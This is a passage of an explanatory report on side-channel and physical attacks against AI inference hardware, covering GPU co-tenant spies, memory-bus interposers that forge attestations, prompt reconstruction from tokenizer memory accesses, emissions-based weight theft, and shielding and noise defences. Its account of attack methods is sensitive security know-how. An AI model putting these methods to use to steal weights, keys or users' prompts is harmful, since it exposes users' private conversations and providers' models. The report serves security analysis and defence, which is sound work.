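The researchers supplied both the victim and the spy in all these experiments, so none tested a spy running alongside a stranger's language model in a commercial cloud. Of these GPU attacks, only SparLeak recovered the words of a response, and it needs an unpartitioned GPU.

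The published studies only partly describe what large providers do. According to the study of host memory, clouds rent individual GPUs to different customers, which rules out SparLeak and the attacks on partitions but leaves the host-memory channel open. Nazaraliyev and colleagues say expensive machines like the GH200 are often shared, with each customer's partition assigned to a container. They also point out that the GH200 doesn't support the stronger separation of giving each customer their own driver.

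Whether a spy can rent part of the same GPU depends partly on the model's size. An H100 split seven ways gives each partition about 10 GB of memory, enough for at most five billion 16-bit weights with no room for a KV cache. A model with 70 billion weights needs several whole GPUs, so a spy can't rent a partition beside it. Its users are more likely to share a serving program, and they may be able to observe delays over the network without running their own code on the GPU.

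These attacks are therefore most plausible against small models on shared machines. A small model can receive very private questions, and if it is lightly used, it may process them one at a time, which the attacks require.

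## Taps on the memory bus and the limits of confidential computing

Partitions and cleared memory protect customers from one another, but not from whoever runs the server. A cloud provider's administrator, or a hacker with the same privileges, can normally read prompts, responses and weights directly from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using hardware to encrypt and isolate the workload. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta uses it for AI features in WhatsApp and that Anthropic has developed a loader that runs models inside it.

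### What the customer gets

The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a separate computer that the host simulates in software. The host's processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator's software never holds. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia extends the protection to its GPUs and their link to the processor.

Encryption alone doesn't protect a customer who has connected to the wrong machine. Before sending anything secret, the customer asks for an attestation, a signed statement of what hardware and software is running. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes how the customer uses this statement to decide whether to release secrets. For example, a company could upload its weights encrypted and hand over the decryption key only after checking the attestation.

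*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how a customer can verify the GPU. Nvidia burns a private key into each H100 and destroys every other copy. The customer sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a report containing that number and measurements of its firmware. The GPU signs the report with a second key, which the burned-in key certifies. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. Nvidia's attestation service then checks the signature and compares the measurements with known good values. The customer also needs a separate statement about the virtual machine, which the CPU produces.

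### What Nvidia encrypts

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so software in the virtual machine encrypts the data again and places it in an open area of host memory. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that this encryption uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. AES-GCM uses a new number to encrypt each message, so the same text looks different each time, and adds a tag that exposes any alteration.

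When eight H100-generation GPUs serve one virtual machine, the data that passes between them over NVLink is unencrypted, including the intermediate results of a large model. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt this data.

Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves it unprotected and that Blackwell's B100 adds encryption. According to *CloakLM* (2026), both generations control which programs may read the memory but don't encrypt it, because decrypting the weights on every pass would slow the model too much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes prompts, KV cache and weights as protected in GPU memory, which could mean encryption or only access control.

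*CloakLM* is probably right. Nertney and Mandakolathur present encrypted NVLink as new in Blackwell but make no such claim for GPU memory, and they describe data as encrypted when it enters or leaves the GPU. They mention keys for "GPU memories" once but don't explain them. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the design together from scattered documents and experiments. Because Nvidia publishes the source code of only one component, the paper offers only informed speculation about some of the others.

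In this mode, the GPU also erases leftover data and clears its registers during a reset, and it blocks access to its memory until it has finished.

### What the promise excludes

Nvidia's threat model covers "basic physical attacks" and excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". One stated goal is to prevent taps on the PCIe link to the GPU, or on the host's DDR memory, from leaking data or code. However, Nertney and Mandakolathur leave protecting host memory to the processor's manufacturer, and both Intel and AMD exclude this kind of physical attack.

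To limit side channels, they describe how the GPU restricts what the server's remote-management chip can see. The GPU also disables its debugging port and the performance counters that could reveal what a program is doing. These measures don't stop an attacker from using an antenna, a probe or a clamp on the power cable. Encryption doesn't either, because the GPU's arithmetic circuits have to work on decrypted numbers. In principle, the attacks on weights and hidden states described earlier would work just as well on a GPU in confidential mode. Attacks by other tenants sharing the GPU are less of a concern, since the modes Nvidia currently supports give a virtual machine whole GPUs rather than MIG partitions.

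### Why GPU memory is harder to tap

Host memory comes in removable modules that plug into slots on the motherboard. An attacker can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot and observe everything that passes between them. The slot is a standard part, so the same interposer fits many servers.

The H100 has no such slot, because its memory is in the same package as the processor. Each stack of memory connects to the processor through more than a thousand data wires, which run through a thin layer of silicon underneath. To tap them, an attacker would have to open the package and make contact with wires far finer than those of a memory slot, while keeping the GPU running. This would count as a sophisticated attack. But if the memory holds unencrypted data, an attacker who succeeded could read the weights and KV cache directly.

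*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) lists memory integrated this closely as one of two principled defences against attacks on memory modules, but notes that it is inflexible and limits the amount of memory. A server with half a terabyte or more of host memory therefore relies on modules, which makes the processor the easier end of the system to attack.

### How encryption can reveal repeated values

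Server processors encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes. Intel uses a method called AES-XTS, which in simplified form is

*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*,

where *P* is the original data, *C* is its encrypted form, *E* is encryption with a secret key, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. *T* depends on the memory address. The same data looks different at two addresses, but nothing in the formula changes over time. Writing the same data to the same address always produces the same *C*, which is why cryptographers call the encryption deterministic.

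In this invented example, a program writes "yes", "no" and "yes" to one address.

| Data written | Deterministic encryption | Encryption with a new number each time |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 7F2A | 7F2A |
| no | C913 | 04BE |
| yes | 7F2A | D371 |

Someone watching the wires can see from the middle column that the first and third values are equal. If they learn the first, they also know the third. An attacker who can make the system encrypt known values can build a dictionary this way without learning the key.

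In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) call this a step back from Intel's earlier design for personal computers, and explain that it allowed Intel to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The alternative, an eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, would take up the equivalent of an eighth of the memory, or 128 GB at that size, and the processor would have to fetch and check a counter for each access.

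A dictionary works only if the data has few possible values. A 16-byte block can hold four 4-byte token IDs, and Llama's vocabulary allows about 2.7 × 10²⁰ combinations of them, far too many to list. An observer might notice when a standing instruction reappears at the same address, but would struggle to read a new prompt.

Cryptographic keys are easier, because programs process them in small pieces. To sign a message, a program picks a secret random number *k* and uses it a few bits at a time. At each step it reads one entry from a small table. With four bits per step, the table has only 16 entries, and an observer who recognises the entry learns four bits of *k*. A 256-bit number takes 64 steps. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, and the signing key *d* follows from

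*d* = (*sk* − *h*) / *r*,

where *h* is a number computed from the message and the arithmetic is modulo a known prime. One fully observed signature is therefore enough, and Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key from a single signing operation.

### Three attacks from 2025

Researchers published three interposer attacks in autumn 2025. They differ in the type of memory they target and in whether the interposer only reads the signals on the memory bus or also interferes with them.

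| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Interposer | Listens | Redirects data | Listens |
| Reported cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Protection broken | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX, Intel's older technology, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. In *WireTap*, Seto, Duran and colleagues (2025) used the repeated values to recover an Intel server's key for signing attestations. This took them 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Keysight (2025), a maker of measuring instruments, explains that with the key they could forge attestations that a customer can't tell from real ones.

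Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack that cost about $10. BadRAM made two memory addresses point to the same location, so an attacker could reach protected data through the second address. The manufacturers responded by checking for such duplicates. Battering RAM's interposer redirects addresses only after the attacker flips a switch, so it can look like ordinary hardware at first. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or replace it with an older copy (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven concludes that the underlying hardware is still exposed despite the fixes for BadRAM.

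TEE.fail matters most for AI customers because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers, and breaks TDX, one of the technologies that Nvidia's confidential mode relies on. Chuang and colleagues took a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, and recovered the key that its processor uses to certify its attestation keys. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides the encrypted data from the operator's software, but someone with a tap on the memory bus can still read that data.

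Lee, Jung and colleagues had tapped a memory bus in 2020 (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Chuang's group used second-hand parts, and considers the attack cheap enough for hobbyists to carry out.

An attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, because the interposer monitors only one of at least 16 memory channels and the operating system has to place the targeted data on that channel. A dishonest operator already has this control, but a visitor or repair technician would have to break into the software as well as open the server.

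### What happened to GPU attestation

Using a forged Intel processor statement, Chuang and colleagues ran an AI chat program on an unprotected machine that still passed Nvidia's attestation. They presented a genuine, validly signed report from a GPU in another computer as their own. The processor's statement is meant to assure the customer that the GPU belongs to the protected machine they are talking to, but the stolen key let the researchers forge that statement.

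The TEE.fail researchers didn't extract an Nvidia GPU's burned-in key, break the encryption on its link or read its memory. The claim in the news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that TEE.fail defeats the protections of all three chipmakers is therefore misleading for Nvidia. However, this distinction helps the customer little, because once their prompt reaches an unprotected machine, the machine's operator can read it from memory.

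The forger doesn't need access to the victim's data centre either. A key from one processor can sign statements on behalf of any machine, so an attacker can buy a server and work on it at home. They must then get customers to connect to their machine. This is easy in the blockchain networks that Chuang and colleagues attacked, where anyone with a valid attestation may join. But a customer of a large cloud provider connects to that provider's servers, so an attacker would need to be an insider or redirect the connection.

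### The manufacturers' replies

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. It lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also says such attacks are out of scope, and gives this as the reason AMD plans no countermeasures. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it can't fix the encryption in current processors with an update.

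Both companies had stated this limit before the attacks, so they didn't break a promise. Server protections of this type assume that the data centre keeps intruders away from the hardware. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator, who has physical access to the servers. As the manufacturers define it, confidential computing protects these customers from an administrator working remotely but not from one who tampers with the hardware. Nvidia's stated goal is to stop taps on host memory, which is more than its partners are willing to guarantee.

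Because attestations can be forged, some services now check where a machine is, or accept only processors known to be in secure buildings. This is sensible, but it means trusting a data centre again.

### Prompts recovered without touching the machine

TDXRay shows that even a remote administrator can learn a lot about a prompt. Hornetz and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the host's software but has no physical access and can't decrypt the virtual machine's memory. They targeted the step in which the processor splits a prompt into tokens. The program looks up pieces of the prompt in a stored vocabulary, so the memory addresses it reads depend on the prompt's words.

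The host can follow these reads even though the contents stay encrypted. Intel lets the host temporarily block pages of the virtual machine's memory, normally so that it can move or reorganise them. When the program touches a blocked page, the virtual machine stops and the host learns which page it was. The host then unblocks that page, resumes the virtual machine and waits for the next stop. To narrow the location from 4,096 bytes to 64, the host times its own attempts to read the protected memory. Each attempt returns only zeros, but the time it takes shows whether the victim's data is in the cache.

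From a single recording, Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed prompts with an average similarity to the originals of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. A reconstruction could score well on similarity while getting a name or a number wrong. Still, these results are much stronger evidence of a threat to private questions than the prompt reconstructions from the Raspberry Pi.

Running the model on a GPU doesn't prevent the attack. Cache attacks on the embedding table fail when the GPU does the lookup, but the CPU normally still splits the text into tokens. Batching on the GPU doesn't help either, because the CPU has already tokenized each prompt by then. A busy server might tokenize several users' prompts at the same time, which would mix their traces. The researchers' standard set-up had one virtual CPU and fixed clock speeds, so it had less noise than such a server.

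Intel's threat model for TDX excludes this kind of side channel and leaves software developers to defend against it. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, and they describe the slowdown as acceptable. A chat service could also tokenize the text on the user's own device and send only token IDs to the server. That would remove this leak, although the server's software would still have to avoid memory lookups that depend on the IDs.

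### Keys as a fourth target

A protected machine's keys are also worth stealing, because they are tiny and a single key may give an attacker access to the prompts, responses and weights. An Intel attestation key is 32 bytes long, while a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB, over four billion times as much. Over a covert channel of 20 bits per second, like the one between GPUs that share host memory, the key would take 13 seconds to send and the model nearly 1,800 years.

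Keys also suit side-channel attacks because long-lived keys, like weights, stay fixed while the machine uses them repeatedly. An attacker can check a recovered signing key against its public key to confirm that it is exactly right, but has no such test for a reconstructed prompt.

| Key | What a thief could do with it | Recovered in the 2025 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Intel attestation key | Pose as a protected machine and read what customers send it | Yes |
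| GPU's burned-in identity key | Pose as a genuine Nvidia GPU | No |
| Memory key of one virtual machine | Read its prompts, responses and any weights in host memory | No |
| Session key for the link to the GPU | Decrypt recorded traffic between processor and GPU | No |

An attacker with an attestation key can read whatever customers send from then on, but can't use the key to decrypt old recordings, because the virtual machine and the GPU agree on new session keys each time they start. If a model's owner releases the decryption key for the weights to a forged machine, the attacker gets the complete model without having to recover it one weight at a time.

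Stealing the session key could be the more direct attack on a genuine machine. Nvidia's driver agrees on the key with the GPU through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the driver's half of the calculation runs in the virtual machine, whose memory a tap can observe. Chuang and colleagues recovered a private key of this general type from a blockchain program. They didn't show that the same method works on Nvidia's driver, which would depend on how the driver does the arithmetic. If it did work, the attacker could read the token IDs sent to the GPU and the results it returns, as well as the weights if they recorded the traffic while the model was loading.

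## What the cases share and how far they carry over to a data centre

The table compares the seven kinds of attack described so far. Where several studies used the same channel, it combines their best results.

| Attack and channel | Hardware | Distance or access | Information recovered | Prior knowledge | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA and Kraken: radio emissions | Jetson boards | Probe at the chip | 288 to 9,564 weights | Architecture, inputs and arrangement of the calculation | EfficientNet-B0, with millions of weights |
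| ModelSpy: radio emissions | Gaming cards | Antenna up to about 6 m away | Architecture, with some errors | Recordings from a similar card and software | ResNet-101 and BERT variants |
| Raspberry Pi attack: radio emissions | CPU of a Raspberry Pi 5 | Probe under the circuit board | Exact tokens for 50 practised words; approximate prompts | Practice recordings; public weights for the prompts | Llama 3.2 1B |
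| Power studies: power draw and heat | A40, H200 and others | The GPU's own sensor, or a clamp on its cable | Training or inference; model family | Recordings of similar workloads | 21 billion weights |
| LeftoverLocals: leftover memory | AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination GPUs | Program on the same GPU | Exact tokens of a response, with some errors | Public weights | 7 billion weights |
| SparLeak: shared cache and TLB | L20 | Program on the same unpartitioned GPU | Facts about the question; 87% of response tokens | The service's standing instruction; practice questions | 8 billion weights |
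| TEE.fail: tap on the memory bus | Server processors with DDR5 | An opened server and control of its operating system | Keys for forging attestations | How the program calculates signatures | None, since the targets were keys |

### Detail fades with distance

The largest model in the table had about 21 billion weights, and its power draw revealed only what kind of work the GPU was doing. Coarse information like this can be detected from farthest away because it comes from changes in the whole chip's activity that last milliseconds or longer, while the signal from a single multiplication is hidden by thousands of others. Antennas have picked up a model's layers from up to about six metres away, and the number of tokens in a response from no more than one metre. Some coarse information also leaks over the internet. Alhalawani and colleagues describe Whisper Leak, an attack that infers the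 topic of a prompt from the size and timing of encrypted packets, without any access to the server.

Recovering coarse facts also requires less preparation. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) recorded the emissions of an FPGA while it classified handwritten digits, as part of *SoK*, their review of published physical attacks on neural networks. Their software identified the digit 88.6% of the time without information about the network's architecture or weights, though they had trained it on labelled recordings from the same device.

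Attackers have so far recovered exact tokens only with a probe on the board, from data left in memory, or on hardware that they share or control. They have recovered hundreds or thousands of weights only with a probe very close to the chip, and only from small image-recognition networks. With an antenna a metre away, Horvath and colleagues ranked the correct value of one Llama 3.2 1B weight first among the candidates, but they assumed that they already knew the other seven weights in the sum. The 2024 review by Horváth and colleagues lists 27 studies, six of them on GPUs. Five of those six recovered architectures, one recovered weights, and none recovered a user's input. No study on the list attacked a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the studies that targeted weights demonstrated their method on a single 3 by 3 kernel, which has nine weights.

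### What averaging can and can't do

Suppose that changing a weight makes the signal 1 unit stronger, and that random noise typically shifts each reading by 50 units. In one recording, the signal is a fiftieth of the noise. Adding up *N* recordings makes the signal *N* times as large, but random errors partly cancel, so the noise grows only by a factor of √*N*:

signal-to-noise ratio = (*N* × 1) / (√*N* × 50) = √*N* / 50.

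To raise the ratio to 5, the attacker needs 62,500 recordings, which makes √*N* equal to 250. A server that makes one pass every 8 milliseconds uses the weight that many times in a little over eight minutes. A sentence in a private conversation goes through the model once, so its ratio stays at one fiftieth however long the attacker waits.

The recordings have to line up in time, or averaging blurs the signal along with the noise. In their antenna experiment, Horvath and colleagues found so much variation in timing that they had to align the recordings at several points and combine the results. The noise also has to be random, because averaging doesn't remove interference that repeats with every pass.

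A single token can give an attacker more than one observation, because the last multiplication on the Raspberry Pi used each number in the hidden state 128,256 times. If every use leaked equally and the attacker could separate them all, one pass would multiply the ratio by √128,256, or about 358, raising a fiftieth to about 7. No real attack comes close to this ideal, but Horváth and colleagues describe several that recovered a network's input by dividing one recording into its separate multiplications.

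### Many users in one batch

Batching removes much of this advantage because the same weights multiply every user's hidden state. Suppose two users share a batch, and the first number in their hidden states is 3 for one and 5 for the other. If the signal were proportional to the products, it would depend only on the total of 8. The attacker couldn't tell 3 and 5 from 2 and 6, even with 128,256 perfect measurements. Real emissions aren't this simple, and a probe close enough to distinguish individual registers might separate the users. From farther away, the attacker would mostly learn about the batch as a whole.

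Batching protects conversations much better than it protects weights. Kraken's model of the chip adds up 16 calculations that use the same weight with known inputs. If strangers supply 15 of those inputs, the attacker can predict only one calculation. The correlation falls to a quarter of its previous value, so the attack needs 16 times as many recordings. Kraken's 300,000 recordings would become 4.8 million, which a server making a pass every 8 milliseconds would produce in under 11 hours. An attacker who fills the whole batch with their own prompts avoids this delay.

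A GPU's clock speed may also change under heavier load, but a receiver tuned to the original frequency may still pick up the leak. When Horvath and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 128, their graphics card's clock went from 2,565 to 2,865 MHz. The leak at 2,565 MHz was only slightly weaker, and the signal at 2,865 MHz was negligible. They suggest that the clock was jumping between the two speeds.

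### Models split across GPUs

Splitting a model across GPUs makes its weights harder to steal. If eight GPUs each hold an eighth of every layer, a probe on one of them can reach at most an eighth of the weights. One probe position may also not be enough within a single chip. It was in theory enough for the small network in Kraken, but Horvath and colleagues expect larger models to require more positions, and an H100 spreads its work across more than a hundred multiprocessors.

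Splitting the model across GPUs does less to protect the response. If the GPUs divide each layer between them, each still needs the whole hidden state, so the attacker can look for it on any of the eight GPUs. If each GPU instead holds a different group of layers, only the one with the last group performs the final multiplication, so the attacker has to find that GPU.

The architecture may even be easier to infer when GPUs divide each layer between them, because they work on the same layer at the same time and then wait for one another. An antenna that can't separate their signals would still pick up the shared timing pattern. ModelSpy treats several GPUs as a problem of separating mixed signals, which fits GPUs running different models but not GPUs running one model in step.

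### Mixture-of-experts routing

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of a layer's specialised subnetworks. If a layer has 256 experts and uses eight for each token, a given expert processes one token in 32. An attacker who wants that expert's weights therefore needs about 32 times as many tokens to get the same number of observations. The attacker also has to know which tokens went to that expert.

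Routing creates a new leak for conversations because the choice of experts depends on the text. It changes which parts of memory the GPU reads and, if different GPUs hold different experts, how much data they exchange. Fu and colleagues' power attack exploited such differences in workload. Batching also hides much of this. With one token in the batch, a given expert is active about 3% of the time. With 128 independent tokens, at least one of them uses it 98% of the time, so observing that it is active reveals very little about any one user. The number of tokens sent to each expert still varies, but it depends on the text of every user in the batch.

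### Low-precision numbers

Data centres increasingly store weights in 8 bits or fewer, which leaves the attacker fewer values to try. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, compared with 5,106 plausible ones for a 16-bit weight in Llama's first layer. Horváth and colleagues expect 8-bit floating-point formats to make attacks faster and reduce errors. They cite attacks that recovered the single-bit weights of binary networks with up to 100% accuracy.

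Storing weights in a smaller format helps only an attacker who can isolate one weight at a time, because chips use the saved space to process more weights at once. In the Kraken experiments, the instruction for 16-bit weights added up eight products before storing a result, while the one for 8-bit weights could add up 16. Guessing all the weights in a sum therefore means guessing 128 bits in either case.

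Horvath and colleagues point out that compression itself leaks some information about the weights. A common method scales each block of weights so that the largest takes the largest available value. An attacker who knows the method therefore knows that this value occurs in the block. If all values are equally likely, this gives the attacker only about two bits of information about a block of 32 8-bit weights, which holds 256 bits in all, because the attacker knows neither the weight's position nor the scale.

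Low precision didn't protect the response on the Raspberry Pi, where Alhalawani and colleagues ran the last multiplication with 6-bit weights and an 8-bit hidden state. Lower-precision numbers flip fewer bits, so each multiplication probably emits a weaker signal, but nobody has measured how much this helps on a data-centre GPU.

### Heat spreaders and liquid cooling

A data-centre GPU can draw 700 watts, and its chip sits under a metal cooler or a liquid-cooled plate. Someone who removes the cooling has to replace it at once or the GPU will shut down. Horvath and colleagues warn that removing the cooler could easily damage even a gaming card, and that overheating could ruin the attack.

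The cooler covers only one side, so a server board may still have a spot underneath that leaks well, as the Raspberry Pi's did, though the attacker would have to reach it without disconnecting anything. Cooling is a serious obstacle to a probe but does little against an antenna, because the board and its wiring also radiate. It makes no difference to a spy program or a tap on the host's memory.

### Rooms full of similar machines

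Crowding matters most for antennas. The NSA's old rule of running at least ten teletypewriters at once relied on the same effect. Suppose an antenna is one metre from a server with eight GPUs, and 40 identical servers stand four metres from the antenna. In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so each distant GPU contributes a sixteenth as much as a near one. If each near GPU contributes one unit of power, the eight near GPUs contribute 8 units and the 320 distant ones contribute 20, so a target GPU in the near server accounts for 1/28 of the total, about 3.6%.

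Moving closer to a server reduces interference from the other servers, but not from the seven other GPUs in the same case. A real room would also have metal racks that block some signals and reflect others. The attacker could use a directional antenna, or try to separate the machines by small differences in their clock speeds. This could work for slow patterns such as the sequence of layers, but is much less promising for individual numbers, whose signals spread over a wide range of frequencies and overlap.

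### How far to extrapolate

The first reason to discount the laboratory results is that recovering a few weights does not give an attacker a working model. Horváth and colleagues argue that errors grow from layer to layer, because the attacker uses the weights recovered from one layer to calculate the inputs to the next. In their example, each value in the second layer depends on 27 values from the first, so the random error becomes about five times (√27) as large. They simulated an imperfect theft by adding noise to the weights of image networks. MobileNet, a small network for phones, needed a correlation above 0.9994 between the noisy and true weights to keep its accuracy above 77.8%. They compare this with an extraction accuracy of 99.75%, the best they think existing attacks could achieve on such a network.

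This comparison is not decisive, because an extraction accuracy isn't necessarily a correlation. The noise simulation also fits 8-bit weights poorly, which the attacker recovers either exactly or not at all. But the comparison shows that a low error rate in the first layer is weak evidence that the rest of the network can be stolen.

Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, reaches a similar conclusion in *Spilling the Neural Tea*, an April 2026 post on the ACM computer architecture group's blog, Computer Architecture Today. He writes that no existing side channel can reliably recover weights at the scale of a language model, and that complete recovery may be too ambitious even for a smaller vision model.

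Sceptics can add that the laboratory attacks benefited from fixed clock speeds, single requests and cooperative victims, and that researchers tend to choose devices that leak well. Operators batch requests, split models and cool their hardware to save money or keep the machines running, so these obstacles to an attack will exist even where nobody is thinking about side channels. The headline of Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* does not reflect these limits, as the attack it describes recovered layers from gaming cards.

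The argument for the opposite view is that the attacks have improved quickly. Researchers recovered weights from microcontrollers in 2019, from a GPU's general-purpose cores in 2023 and from its Tensor Cores in 2026. Alhalawani and colleagues recovered words from a Transformer two years after a review that listed no attack on one. The price of equipment for tapping a memory bus fell from about $170,000 to under $1,000. Some attacks also still work fairly well when conditions change. Chen and colleagues report that SparLeak kept over 90% of its effectiveness when they added system noise or updated the model.

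Rakin also argues that a thief doesn't need the exact weights, only a copy that gives the same answers on the inputs the thief cares about. He suggests using side channels to learn coarse facts about the weights, such as how many are zero, their signs or how the operator compressed them, and then training a substitute. This largely answers the point about accumulating errors, since the MobileNet simulation didn't retrain the damaged networks. But Rakin presents the usefulness of such facts as a question for research, and an attacker who can send a model enough queries to train a substitute may not need a side channel.

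States may also be ahead of the published work. The NSA's account of how Bell's engineers discovered the problem was still secret in 1972, nearly 30 years after the events. An intelligence agency can buy the same servers as its target, practise on them for months and recruit someone with access to the building. Public papers are therefore a poor guide to what such an agency can do, although secrecy isn't evidence that any particular attack works.

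Secret research could overcome some of the obstacles more easily than others. A better algorithm might greatly reduce the search for weights, and better probes might separate circuits that researchers who publish their work can't. But no algorithm can record a past conversation again, or restore detail that the capacitors smoothed away before the current reached the power cable. It is therefore less certain that weight theft will remain impractical because of the computation it takes than that a power meter won't reveal a user's words.

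The most useful experiment not yet published would be to place a probe or an antenna near a data-centre GPU while it processes a batch of requests from different users, and try to recover words the attacker had never profiled. Failure would not rule out success by a better-equipped attacker, but even partial success would be much stronger evidence of a threat to chat services than another result from a small board.

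## Shielding, noise and isolation as defences

A few general measures weaken many of these attacks, so an operator can start protecting a data centre before anyone knows which ones would work there. Distance, metal shielding and noise make emissions harder to record. Dedicated machines keep other customers off the same hardware, and some software scrambles the model's layout in memory.

### Distance and guards

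In open space, the power an antenna receives falls with the square of its distance from the source. Engineers express this loss in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, so doubling the distance weakens the signal by 6 dB. Horvath and colleagues used two million recordings from one metre to rank candidates for a few of Llama's weights. At 50 metres, the signal would be 2,500 times (34 dB) weaker, and the attacker would need 2,500 times as many recordings. A server that runs one pass every 8 milliseconds would take about 15 months to produce them. This is a rough estimate, since one metre may still be in the near field of a large graphics card. An eavesdropper on a private conversation can't compensate for the weaker signal by recording for longer.

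Ordinary walls protect less well than distance, as ModelSpy's test through concrete showed. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites an experiment in which researchers used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. The operator therefore has to control the space around the room as well as access to it.

Keeping outsiders at a distance doesn't stop a technician with a probe or a clamp. RAND's third security level calls for regular sweeps for unauthorised devices, the fourth bans phones and laptops near the weights, and the fifth forbids anyone to work on the system alone.

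### Metal enclosures

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives figures for shielding AI servers. It came out of a three-week research sprint, so its second-hand figures and cost estimates are best treated as rough. It covers the case of a government that has agreed to inspections but tries to smuggle data out, which is harder to prevent than accidental leakage.

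At 800 MHz, a radio wave loses about 9 dB for every 7 micrometres of mild steel it passes through, so one millimetre would weaken the wave by more than 1,200 dB. Real enclosures block much less because they have doors, joints and openings. MIRI reports that some enclosures designed to an NSA specification achieve about 100 dB of attenuation between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. An AI rack is harder to enclose because it needs thick power cables, optical fibres and a lot of cooling. MIRI suggests running these through channels with at least two right-angle bends and covering the air vents with honeycomb mesh.

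An ordinary computer case cannot replace such an enclosure. MIRI cites an experiment in which a program deliberately transmitted data through a computer's memory signals. The range was about 3 metres with a metal case and over 8 metres with a glass one. If the signal weakened with distance as it would in open space, the metal case blocked only about 9 dB more than the glass one.

Slow magnetic fields are also hard to block. In measurements that MIRI cites, a centimetre of copper let through fields below 200 Hz almost evenly but completely blocked fields by 100 kHz. Another experiment sent 40 bits per second through a metal cage by varying a processor's workload. At 17 bits per token, a planted program could send about two tokens a second this way. An enclosure therefore hides the fast signals from individual calculations much better than slow changes in workload.

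### How weak the signal has to be

The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the highest rate at which a sender can transmit data reliably through a noisy channel:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + SNR),

where *C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and SNR is the signal's power divided by the noise power. Suppose an operator wants to hold a band 1 GHz wide to 1 kilobit per second:

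log₂(1 + SNR) = 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000001

SNR = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.00000069

The signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or about 62 dB below it.

Whether 1 kilobit per second is low enough depends on what the operator wants to protect. At that rate, a hidden sender would need almost 18 years to transmit 70 billion 8-bit weights. But it could send about 59 tokens per second, enough to transmit a conversation as the model writes it. It could send a 256-bit key in a quarter of a second. MIRI tolerates a few kilobits per second because it is mainly concerned with undeclared computing. The operator would have to push the signal about 97 dB below the noise to limit the sender to one token a minute.

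The formula gives the limit for a deliberate sender who encodes the data as efficiently as possible. The same limit applies to a GPU that leaks by accident, provided its signal is no stronger and the attacker's receiver has at least as much noise. Such a GPU will normally leak far less, because its emissions aren't designed to carry a message. Averaging doesn't get around the limit, because a million recordings raise the signal-to-noise ratio a millionfold but also take a million times as long.

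However, the formula can't be used to calculate how much a GPU actually leaks, and a low limit doesn't protect every secret. Identifying one illness out of 60 takes only about six bits. Over a year, a leak of 1 kilobit per second adds up to about 4 GB of information about the weights. The limit applies only at the locations where the operator has worked out the signal and the noise, because a probe inside the enclosure receives a much stronger signal than an antenna outside.

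### Power filters and deliberate noise

An enclosure needs filters on its power cables, or signals will leak out along them. The filters have to pass the 60 Hz supply, and MIRI reports that commercial TEMPEST-grade filters typically also pass frequencies in the kilohertz range. With filters alone, a deliberate sender could therefore exceed a kilobit per second. If a filter passes 10 kHz of bandwidth, the Shannon–Hartley limit for each cable is 10,000 bits per second when the hidden sender's signal is as strong as the noise, and about 67,000 when it is 100 times stronger. MIRI counts 64 power cables for a group of eight racks, which at the higher rate would allow up to 4.3 million bits per second in total.

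Filters also do little to hide the type of workload, because they let through slow changes in power, which are enough to distinguish training from inference. The fine detail they remove is mostly missing from the cable already. To hide training from someone measuring the supply, an operator would have to keep the power draw nearly constant, for example by running dummy calculations, which wastes electricity.

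A jammer can cover the remaining radio signals with noise. The noise has to be unpredictable, or the attacker can subtract it. If the noise rises by 20 dB, an attacker who averages recordings needs 100 times as many.

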